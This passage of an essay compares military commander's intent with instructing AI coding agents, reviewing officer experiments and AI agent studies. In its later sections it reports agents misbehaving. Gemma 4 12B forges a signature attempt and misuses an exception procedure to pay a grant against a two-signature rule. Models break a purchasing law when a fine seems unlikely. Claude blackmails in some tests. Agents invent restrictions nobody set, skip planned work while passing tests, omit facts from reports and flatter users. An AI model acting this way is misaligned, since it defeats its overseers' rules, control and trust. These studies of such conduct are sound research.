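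Horn adds that an immediate crisis may call for direct orders, while the US Army wants subordinates to act on their own when time is short. These views are compatible if Horn's commander is on the scene and can give an order faster than subordinates could agree on what to do. Once subordinates lose contact with the commander, waiting for an order may be slower than acting without one.

### The cost in training and trust

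Ryan lists three things subordinates need to use their initiative well: the willingness and ability to do so, the authority to decide, and information about which direction to take. A statement of intent supplies the information. The other two depend on how the army trains and treats its people, and take far longer to establish.

Subordinates learn to decide for themselves partly by making mistakes. The US Army therefore asks commanders to accept honest mistakes in training, where they do less harm than in battle, and to support the people who made them. Commanders also learn whose judgement they can rely on. This trust grows through shared experience, and the manual describes few ways to build it faster.

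The US Army has found this hard in practice. Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported that, while the Army was preparing the 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Army leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' opportunities to lead. A review of 52 student papers from the US Army War College, published in the college's online journal War Room, identified excessive bureaucracy at home bases as another obstacle. Soldiers get little practice in acting on their own if they need permission for routine matters in peacetime.

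Good doctrine can exist for years without changing how an army fights. Stewart cites a historian who compared the British Army's 1935 regulations with its conduct in the Second World War. The regulations contained ideas that a modern advocate of flexible, fast-moving warfare could be proud of, but the army that fought under them was "ponderous and positional".

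## Do subordinates do what the commander meant when the plan fails?

The military record is mixed. In Sicily, scattered American paratroopers missed their drop zones but still served the purpose of their orders. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him 48 hours to reach it and tell him not to signal for more men or vehicles. His brigade commanders then failed to coordinate with each other, and on one occasion a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that the army's "capacity for misadventure" had been limitless.

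Stories like these can't show how often subordinates do what their commander meant. To find that out, a researcher has to give several officers an order, make the plan fail, and compare their decisions with what the commander wanted. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, did this with four battalions in an experiment that Stewart calls groundbreaking.

### Two surprises for each company commander

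Two of the battalions had tanks, one was mechanised infantry and one was ground cavalry. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent. Their company commanders, four in each battalion, knew only that they would be practising how to write orders at their home base. The experiment had six steps, as Shattuck explains in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*:

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent.
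2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they then presented to the battalion commander.
3. A researcher read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's higher aim. In the other, the companies completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next.
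4. The battalion commander said what each company commander ought to do in both situations.
5. The company commanders read the same reports and gave their own decisions.
6. The battalion commander compared these decisions with the expected ones.

According to Shattuck, the battalion's statement of intent contained enough information to guide the decision in both situations. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video, so the researchers could see how they reached their decisions (Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*). Former battalion commanders also watched the recordings as neutral observers.

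The 16 company commanders gave 32 responses, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of them matched their intent. The researchers then examined those 17 more strictly. In three cases, the company commander had misread the available information and stayed in place for the wrong reason, so the match was a coincidence. In three others, the response differed substantially from that of the battalion commander, who still accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matching responses out of 32.

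| What counts as a match | Responses out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the battalion commanders accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three coincidences | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the three substantially different responses | 11 | 34% |

The researchers reported the first and last rows, and the middle one follows from their counts. These figures are all imprecise. Even if the 32 responses were independent, a result of 34 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because each company commander gave two of the responses and each battalion commander judged eight.

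### How the matches differed from the misses

Company commanders whose responses matched first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The others generally didn't mention the statement of intent. A few wouldn't decide without more information. Some didn't consider the information they had about enemy units. Others kept to their assigned mission even when an unexpected event nearby put the larger operation at risk. One decided to move his unit without enough time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. In some cases, the two levels of command understood a doctrinal term differently. A company commander who defines "delay" differently from his battalion commander, for instance, may follow the order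 as he reads it and still do the wrong thing.

Only some of these are failures to understand intent. An officer can know exactly what the commander wants and still misjudge how long a move takes. Stewart, in his chapter of the book that Stouffer and Farley edited, points out that the quality of a decision doesn't prove whether the subordinate understood the intent. The experiment therefore measured everything between the order and the decision, including tactical skill and the nerve to act on incomplete information.

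The link between consulting the statement and matching the commander is also hard to interpret. The researchers didn't report how many officers did each. The statement may have helped those who used it, or better officers may both consult the order and make better decisions. The experiment didn't include company commanders who had the same order without a statement of intent, a comparison that would have helped to settle this.

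The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those with longer service didn't appear to match more often. This is surprising if subordinates learn a commander's unstated expectations through shared experience. But with only 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### One expected answer or several acceptable ones

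Stewart objects to how the experiment defined success. The battalion commanders apparently judged whether a response matched their own solution, but a response can differ from that solution and still fall within the commander's intent. The three substantially different responses that the commanders accepted may have done this. Stewart suspects that some of the 15 they rejected also fell within the intent, though he had no way to check.

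If the three accepted responses count as successes, the rate is 44 percent. If all 15 rejected responses count as well, it is 91 percent, but that is unrealistic because some of them didn't serve anyone's intent. The enemy would have caught one company on the move, and some officers kept to their mission while the larger operation was in danger.

The accepted responses also weaken Stewart's objection somewhat, because they show that battalion commanders were willing to approve a solution unlike their own if they thought the reasoning was sound. The commanders could have done the same with the other 15 responses but rejected them. The true rate is therefore probably closer to 44 percent than to 91, but establishing it would require judging each response again, against the limits of the intent.

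Shattuck and Woods partly agree with Stewart about the purpose of a statement of intent. They write that it should define a range of solutions within which subordinates are free to act. In the orders they studied, however, the section on method was often so specific that it prescribed a single course of action, which doesn't help when an unexpected event makes that course impossible. Yet they also say that intent should help subordinates respond as the commander would in their place, which is closer to the standard they used for scoring.

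An exchange at the US Army's National Training Center shows how a commander can state a purpose without dictating how to achieve it. A brigade commander had written a long statement of intent, mostly instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied that if the battalion didn't get it right, another unit "will not be able to get through". The battalion commander could use this answer even if the original instructions no longer worked.

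Geoffrey Hone and colleagues proposed a test that might be fairer. A senior commander would read the subordinates' orders and judge only whether they "use the available forces to best serve my intent", without requiring any particular solution. Nobody had tried this method when Stewart described it in 2008.

### Other measurements of shared intent

Stewart's chapter for Stouffer and Farley reviews eight studies, including Shattuck's. One is Hone's untested proposal and another describes a training program. The other six draw on five experiments, because two of them analyse the same exercise. Most measured whether people understood the commander's intent, and only two examined what subordinates would do after an unexpected event.

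Besides Shattuck's experiment, only Murphy's included unexpected events. He ran it at the Australian exercise where he also surveyed officers about the contents of intent statements. He gave commanders and their subordinates one-sentence descriptions of new situations and had them rank four possible reactions to each by how well they fitted the commander's intent. Some subordinates ranked them much as their commander did, but in one case three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other and not with their superior. Officers with similar training may share expectations that their commander doesn't, so agreement within a team isn't good evidence that its members have understood the order. The sample was too small for Murphy to analyse statistically.

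Andrew Leggatt tested how well people understood the commander's intent during a planning exercise with more than 100 participants from several countries. On each of four days, they classified six statements as true or false according to that intent. Philip Farrell, who analysed the same exercise, found that they were right about 70 percent of the time, whereas guessing would have given 50 percent. The rate stayed about the same over the four days.

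Participants in the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did better than the rest, but only at rejecting false statements, not at recognising true ones. Stewart suggests this is because orders mostly describe what a commander wants, so subordinates may have to rely on unstated expectations to work out what the commander doesn't want. People who deal with the commander more often have more chances to learn those expectations. Stewart didn't have enough information about the false statements to check this explanation.

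Participants from countries where English isn't the main language scored lower but were just as confident. If they didn't realise they had misunderstood, they had no reason to ask for clarification.

In a later exercise, Farrell compared a headquarters in one place with one spread across different locations. Observers rated the first as understanding the commander's orders better at five of six points in time, and both generally improved during the exercise. Participants' ratings of how well other groups' actions fitted the commander's intent also rose over three weeks. This suggests that shared understanding takes time to develop, which seems to conflict with Shattuck's finding on length of service. But Farrell relied on the impressions of people who were present, while Shattuck compared actual decisions.

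In an experiment with American and Singaporean teams, those with basic software were better at telling true statements from false ones than those with more advanced tools. However, the researchers treated the commander's intent and awareness of the current situation as equivalent, so the result may be weak evidence about intent.

### Values compared with preferred actions

In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) varied the statement of intent itself, which none of the experiments above did. In a simulated law enforcement task, some statements told subordinates which actions the commander preferred, and others gave the values by which to rank possible actions. The researchers had people rank courses of action and measured how closely the rankings agreed with the commander's. When the mission changed unexpectedly, statements of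 values produced more agreement than statements of preferred actions.

Suppose a police chief sends officers to arrest a suspect at home. The chief might state preferred actions, telling them to surround the house and then call the suspect out. Or the chief might state values, telling them that the safety of bystanders comes first, then their own safety, then the arrest. If the suspect has already left for a crowded railway station, surrounding the house is useless, but officers who were given the values still know from those priorities not to start a chase on the platform.

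This is the most direct experimental support for giving reasons and priorities in a statement of intent. Many of the American commanders in Klein's sample repeated the plan instead. But this is a single experiment in a simulation, and it measured agreement with the commander's ranking. Stewart's objection partly applies, because two subordinates could rank actions differently and both choose something the commander would accept.

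In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, Hayne, Troup and Li compared two statements in a game. They expected an authoritative statement of the goal to help team members remember it and build a shared picture of the task, and they found significant improvements in measures of how the teams worked. Those measures don't establish that team members chose what the commander would have wanted.

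### What officers know and what they value

Surveys have reached more officers than experiments have, but they record knowledge and attitudes rather than decisions. *Mission Orders in the United States Army* (Johnson, 1990) examines whether the Army's doctrine on mission orders, the kind that mission command calls for, is effective. Johnson, then an army major, surveyed mid-ranking officers, including students at Fort Leavenworth, observers at the National Training Center and members of an armoured division. Johnson asked them to identify the Army's definition of a mission and the characteristics of a mission order, and to describe their own experience with such orders.

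Johnson concluded that the doctrine was workable but not effective at the tactical level, because these officers didn't commonly know it. This conclusion depends on his definition of an effective doctrine as one that officers know and understand, and he inferred the lack of understanding from the lack of knowledge. He didn't test whether units that use mission orders perform better. His result fits a 1986 paper by the US Army Training Board, which concluded, four years after the Army adopted the idea, that the Army neither used mission orders nor trained people to use them.

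In the survey for Firth's *United in Fact?* (2003), British officers at their staff college were about twice as likely as American officers at theirs to rank the higher commander's intent above the task and its purpose.

With 30 officers in each group, a gap of more than 40 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the choices overlap, because an American statement of intent normally includes the purpose. Roughly 70 percent of the Americans chose either the intent or the purpose, so most of them looked beyond the task. Firth was more concerned about the remaining third or so, who chose the task. An officer who treats the task as the most important part of an order has little guidance when the task becomes impossible.

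Answers to a less prominent question in the survey are better evidence about initiative. Both armies let a commander change the "main effort", the activity or unit that matters most at the time, as the situation develops. More than a third of the Americans thought they could do so only with specific, detailed instructions from a senior commander. An officer who believes this might fully understand the intent and still wait for permission. Neither question shows what these officers would do in an operation, because they answered at a college, without a real order or enemy.

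### Backbriefs and practice

Commanders can check subordinates' understanding before an operation by asking for a backbrief, in which subordinates explain how they plan to carry out the order. Shattuck's company commanders did something very similar when they presented their own orders to the battalion commander, and they had a week to prepare. Even so, at most 17 of the 32 later responses matched.

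This shows that a backbrief can leave serious differences undetected. A subordinate who describes how to defend a hill gives the commander a chance to correct that plan, but the two may never discuss what to do if the enemy goes around the hill, which is when the subordinate will need the intent. Backbriefs may still be useful, because all 16 company commanders gave one and the result might have been worse without it.

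Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest using hypothetical situations to check whether subordinates understand the intent. Shattuck's experiment could serve as this kind of training. A unit's second-in-command could write a few situations in which the plan fails but the intent still applies. The commander and each subordinate would separately explain what they would do, then compare their reasoning. All four battalion commanders told Shattuck that taking part had been worthwhile and that they had learned a great deal. None of the battalions repeated the test to see whether they had improved.

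Fire crews have a similar problem when a fire changes direction faster than their leader can issue new instructions. A wildfire safety drill in Colorado in April 2007 included Shattuck's account of the experiment in its materials, though this adds no evidence on how well fire crews interpret intent.

British researchers built a training program called ComITT, which resembles Shattuck's method. Up to four trainees write orders based on those of a higher commander, receive an update on the situation and revise their orders. They also answer questions about how well they understood the commander's intent and whether they think the other trainees understood it the same way. The trainer then uses their answers to lead a discussion. According to Stewart's chapter, trainees found the prototype valuable, but the program had no fixed standard of performance. It therefore could not measure whether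 trainees became better at interpreting intent.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, measured a change. They designed a folding card that fits in a cargo pocket and helps a leader run "what if" discussions in the field. The leader describes a situation, changes one detail, and asks subordinates what they would do and why. The researchers added discussion guidelines because many commanders they interviewed asked one "what if" question after another without exploring the reasons behind the answers.

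Some of the situations don't involve combat. In one sample scenario, a soldier returns from leave and tells his leader he saw a comrade's wife flirting with other men. The leader wants a unit that puts the mission first but always looks after its people, and the team discusses what that means in this case. A written order is unlikely to cover such a case, so the discussion brings out expectations that would otherwise go unstated.

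The study tested the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Each team discussed a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterward, the subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly more closely than before. The members' sense of belonging to a team also rose, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

The study had no comparison group, so the card may not explain these gains. People who have just spent an hour discussing their leader's views will probably give answers closer to the leader's, with or without a card, and leaders may have moved towards their subordinates. The researchers also created the measure of shared understanding for this study and put some of the teams together at random, with a newly selected leader. They measured understanding again right after the discussion and didn't give the teams a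 failed plan to deal with, so the study doesn't show whether the soldiers would have made better decisions than Shattuck's company commanders.

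## How far does the comparison between agents and subordinates hold?

Some programmers treat coding agents much like military subordinates. Wolfe (2026), in *Outcome-Based Instructions*, invokes commander's intent when advising people to give today's models a goal instead of a method. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for agents, also recommends brief instructions that state the end result first and leave out the steps. However, test writers have a program that checks the result, and most developers have no such check for everything they care about.

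*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies mission command to teams of soldiers and robots. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) objects that an agent built on a language model creates its own sub-goals and reorders them as the situation changes, and so ends up "re-conceptualizing the intent" of the commander. But human subordinates do this too, and Shattuck's company commanders matched their commander's intent about half the time at best. The objection is stronger if agents lack something that helps people reinterpret an order well, such as a shared background, access to the person in charge, a chance to check their understanding, memory of the instruction, or responsibility for the result.

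### Shared background

A short statement of intent relies on implicit intent, the expectations that soldiers have already learned. An agent has never served with its developer, but its training may teach it similar expectations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, including respect for "background desiderata". These are standards that users might never think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. They are close to implicit intent as Pigeau and McCann define it, but the document states an aim and doesn't show that training achieves it.

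Training can at least instil a disposition that carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would do something unethical to reach a goal, such as blackmail someone. It did so in 22 percent of tests. Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this to 15 percent, and examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the AI only advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked equally well and used one twenty-eighth as much text. These results concern ethics, while a developer's unstated expectations are mostly about engineering.

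Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Precedent or Intent?* that models share many engineering habits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol add a feature to a small project that left six choices open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text. Without examples in the code, all four models favoured the same option on every choice. But the developer may want something different, just as three officers in Murphy's experiment largely agreed with each other but not with their superior.

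A better test would give agents only a purpose, put them in situations the purpose doesn't cover, and compare their decisions with the developer's. If training works like implicit intent, agents should do well where most programmers would agree and badly where the team has unusual preferences. Chen's results suggest this, since losing a policy did far more damage when it was specific to one organisation than when it was a general safety norm.

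### Explained judgement or checkable rules

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that models have to understand the reasons for their instructions to use good judgement in new situations. Askell and colleagues favour giving reasons because they consider Claude capable enough to exercise judgement as an experienced professional would, and because they worry that training on an unexplained rule teaches a model more than the rule itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping the person.

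Only the first argument applies to instruction files, because the second depends on training and a line in AGENTS.md doesn't train the model. The results of Kutasov and colleagues support the second argument, so they are weak evidence for putting explanations in a file.

Askell and colleagues also concede that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They recommend rules when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. The first reason alone could justify several firm rules for a payments service.

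*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing rules that someone can verify, and then verifying them. Its evidence is 17,930 turns of conversation between people planning their careers and an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent followed countable rules, such as a limit on the length of its replies. It was also told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Nobody would have noticed this without examining the transcripts. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and in *XYEval* a written instruction did make newer models voice more of their objections.

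Wording a principle as a command doesn't make it checkable. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turned 56 of Anthropic's earlier principles into rules. One rule is that a response "must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Models can apply even a clearly written rule like this in different ways.

### Experiments with goals and rules

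To compare purpose with rules, a researcher would give some agents a purpose, others detailed rules and others both, and then put them all in a situation the instructions don't cover. Three experiments each carried out part of this design.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied how directly an instruction stated what to do. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the system prompt stated that the law required certified suppliers, the models chose one 98 percent of the time on average. When it stated only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, the average fell to 70 percent, with individual models ranging from 100 percent (Qwen 3.5 Flash) to 19 percent (GLM 4.7 Flash).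 The researchers treat this as a difference in wording, but the second version, as they quote it, never mentions certificates, so the models had to infer what the regulation was for, and several did so unreliably.

Zhu and colleagues compared a written rule with a code example. They made all the existing code use one option and wanted the agent to use the other. Agents wrote working code with the desired option in 59 of 60 trials when a rule named it and gave it priority over the existing code, in 38 of 60 when they had only a code example, and in none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 trials. This is strong evidence for explicit rules in conflicts that the developer foresees. The rules gave no purpose, so the experiment can't show what stating one would add.

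Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how agents handle unforeseen circumstances. They gave agents a goal and secretly changed something that a successful approach depended on, for instance by making a folder read-only, while keeping the goal achievable. On the first of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. The rate for GPT-5.5, which did best on the unchanged tasks, fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent.

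Failure to notice the change only partly explains this. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 percent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 percent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. Some of Shattuck's officers similarly had the relevant information about the enemy but didn't use it. The agents' success rates aren't comparable with Shattuck's, because a program judged the agents' results and Singh's team selected changes that would defeat the usual approach.

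Practice with surprises helped the small model Qwen3-8B. It solved 11.1 percent of the changed tasks after ordinary training, and 27.6 percent when half of its training tasks contained such changes. Its success on unchanged tasks stayed about the same. Armies use "what if" discussions to prepare soldiers for surprises, but the evidence is better for the model, because the study of the soldiers' discussion card had no comparison group. But Singh and colleagues gave every agent a goal and none a set of detailed rules, so their experiment doesn't show whether a goal or detailed rules would have helped more.

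### Access to the person in charge

Under Army doctrine, subordinates should consult their commander when they can. Shattuck and Murphy's experiments don't show how much consulting helps, because they didn't vary whether subordinates could do it.

An agent can always write a message, but in an unattended session it may go unread for hours. The developer then depends on the agent's report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), simulated supervisors changed their instructions more often when given a fact the agent's report had omitted than when reminded of something they already knew, by 18.9 percentage points. The study did not measure whether the work improved, and few of the new instructions dealt explicitly with the omitted fact.

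An agent that stops and asks may also get no real answer. In one run from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in someone else's name, failed, and correctly reported that the payment was waiting. After a second prompt to continue, it noted that an exception procedure was only for payments the bank had returned, and then used it to pay anyway. The rule was in an internal document, and when the user stated it directly, the model followed it through six such prompts. This is one example with a small model, but it shows that an agent can state what a procedure is for and still misuse it.

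### Planning modes as a backbrief

Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses have a plan mode that resembles a backbrief. The agent explores the project, writes a plan, and waits for the developer to revise or approve it.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, had 16 developers plan two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each developer planned one feature in the harness's plan mode and the other in Waypoint, a tool that lets developers comment on individual assumptions and add acceptance conditions. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised. Every result passed the tests, but so did 16 results that agents produced without a plan, so the tests couldn't show any benefit from planning. One result passed even though the agent had skipped the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

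The researchers also checked whether agents followed the instructions developers had added to the plans. Agents carried out 11 of 18 added instructions in the ordinary plan modes and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. Developers asked for different things in the two cases, which may explain part of the gap. Six of the seven instructions that agents dropped in the ordinary modes were about how to work, such as running a final check. Compaction also tends to lose instructions of this kind.

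Approval is also a weak sign that the developer has checked the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. With Waypoint, developers spent 18 minutes instead of 8 reviewing and revising the plan and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan. An agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5 percent of users' failure reports describe an agent departing from the expected course, a category that includes departures from plans agreed with the user.

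Plan modes may do more to reveal what the user wants. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build or analyse spreadsheets with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent's plan mode asked 99 clarifying questions, and users answered 88 of them. With the plan mode, only 10 percent of users' new requirements came up after they had seen the agent's edits, compared with 35 percent without it. The finished spreadsheets didn't differ notably, and sessions with the plan mode took 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8.

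An agent's plan, like a subordinate's backbrief, mostly covers what its writer expects to happen. Developers could use the remedy Shattuck and Woods suggest by asking the agent during planning what it would do if, say, the card company stopped responding. Neither Felder's study nor Kumar's tested such questions.

### Memory and responsibility

There is better evidence on how agents forget instructions than on how officers do. Researchers have counted how often summaries omit an instruction and shown that reinserting it restores compliance. The experiments on commander's intent didn't measure how much officers forget over days of fighting.

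Agents can also acquire instructions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that agents write for their own later use. Some summaries included restrictions with no basis in the rules or the request, often because the agent had earlier guessed that an action might need approval. Replacing the system prompt's sentence "Some actions need approval" with a precise statement of which actions need it reduced the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. A vague instruction can therefore make an agent too cautious later.

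Responsibility is the condition with the least evidence on either side. An officer who misjudges the intent has to answer for it, and both officer and commander can learn from the mistake. A coding agent learns nothing from the mistake unless someone writes it down, and the developer or the company bears the loss. Accountability could plausibly make people interpret orders more carefully, or it could make them wait for permission, but Shattuck and Murphy didn't vary it.

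Telling an agent the consequences of breaking a rule can make it less likely to comply. When Okamoto and colleagues added to the direct rule that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, average compliance fell from 98 to 84 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 100 to 34. The fine equalled the extra cost of a certified supplier, and the company would probably never have to pay it. Because the agent also had instructions to watch costs, the explanation made breaking the rule look like the less expensive choice. A developer who explains a rule should therefore be careful not to suggest that breaking it would save money.

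### The payments file, written twice

Here is the invented payments service's file as a set of detailed rules:

```
The code that charges cards is in src/charges/.
Run `make test` before every commit.
Never edit the files in migrations/.
If the card company declines a charge, mark the order unpaid.
If a request to the card company fails, retry it up to three times.
Log every charge with its order number.
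```

And here it is as a statement of intent with Klein's seven components:

```
Purpose: Customers can trust us with their cards.
Objective: We charge each order exactly once, and our records match the card company's.
Plan: Change the charging code first, then the pages that use it.
Rationale: A broken page is a nuisance, but a wrong charge costs someone money.
Key decisions: The payments lead decides on refunds and anything we can't undo.
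Anti-goal: Charging a customer twice. A late payment is better than a double one.
Constraints: Run `make test` before every commit. Never edit the files in migrations/.
```

The second file still contains two rules, because a statement of intent can include constraints. The plan fits least well, because Klein's commanders wrote for a single operation, while this file has to serve every future task. A plan would usually belong in the request.

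Suppose a developer asks the agent to add monthly subscriptions and goes home. During a trial run, a request to the card company times out, and the charge may or may not have gone through. Neither file mentions this case. Under the first file, a timeout looks like a failed request, so the agent should retry, which could charge the customer twice. Under the second, it should write code that checks whether the charge exists before retrying. If the code can't find out, the anti-goal favours leaving the order unpaid for now.

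| Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|
| With either file, the agent usually runs the tests and leaves `migrations/` alone, but not always | Evidence from studies of similar rules |
| With the detailed rules, the agent writes code that retries after a timeout | Mostly conjecture; agents tend to follow a file's conventions, but those experiments didn't involve a rule that could harm customers |
| With the statement of intent, the agent's code checks for an existing charge first | Conjecture; in the simulation by Winner and colleagues, values guided people better than preferred actions when the mission changed |
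| If the rules also say "After a timeout, look up the charge before retrying", the agent does so | Good evidence that agents follow such specific rules, though not from this case |

The agent may also get this right with either file. Uncertain charges are a well-known programming problem, so the model's training data probably included the usual solution. Training helps less when the right answer depends on the company. A shop selling tickets for the same evening might rather risk a double charge and refund it, because a late payment would mean an empty seat. The line that ranks a late payment above a double one gives the agent a preference it couldn't have learned from other people's code.
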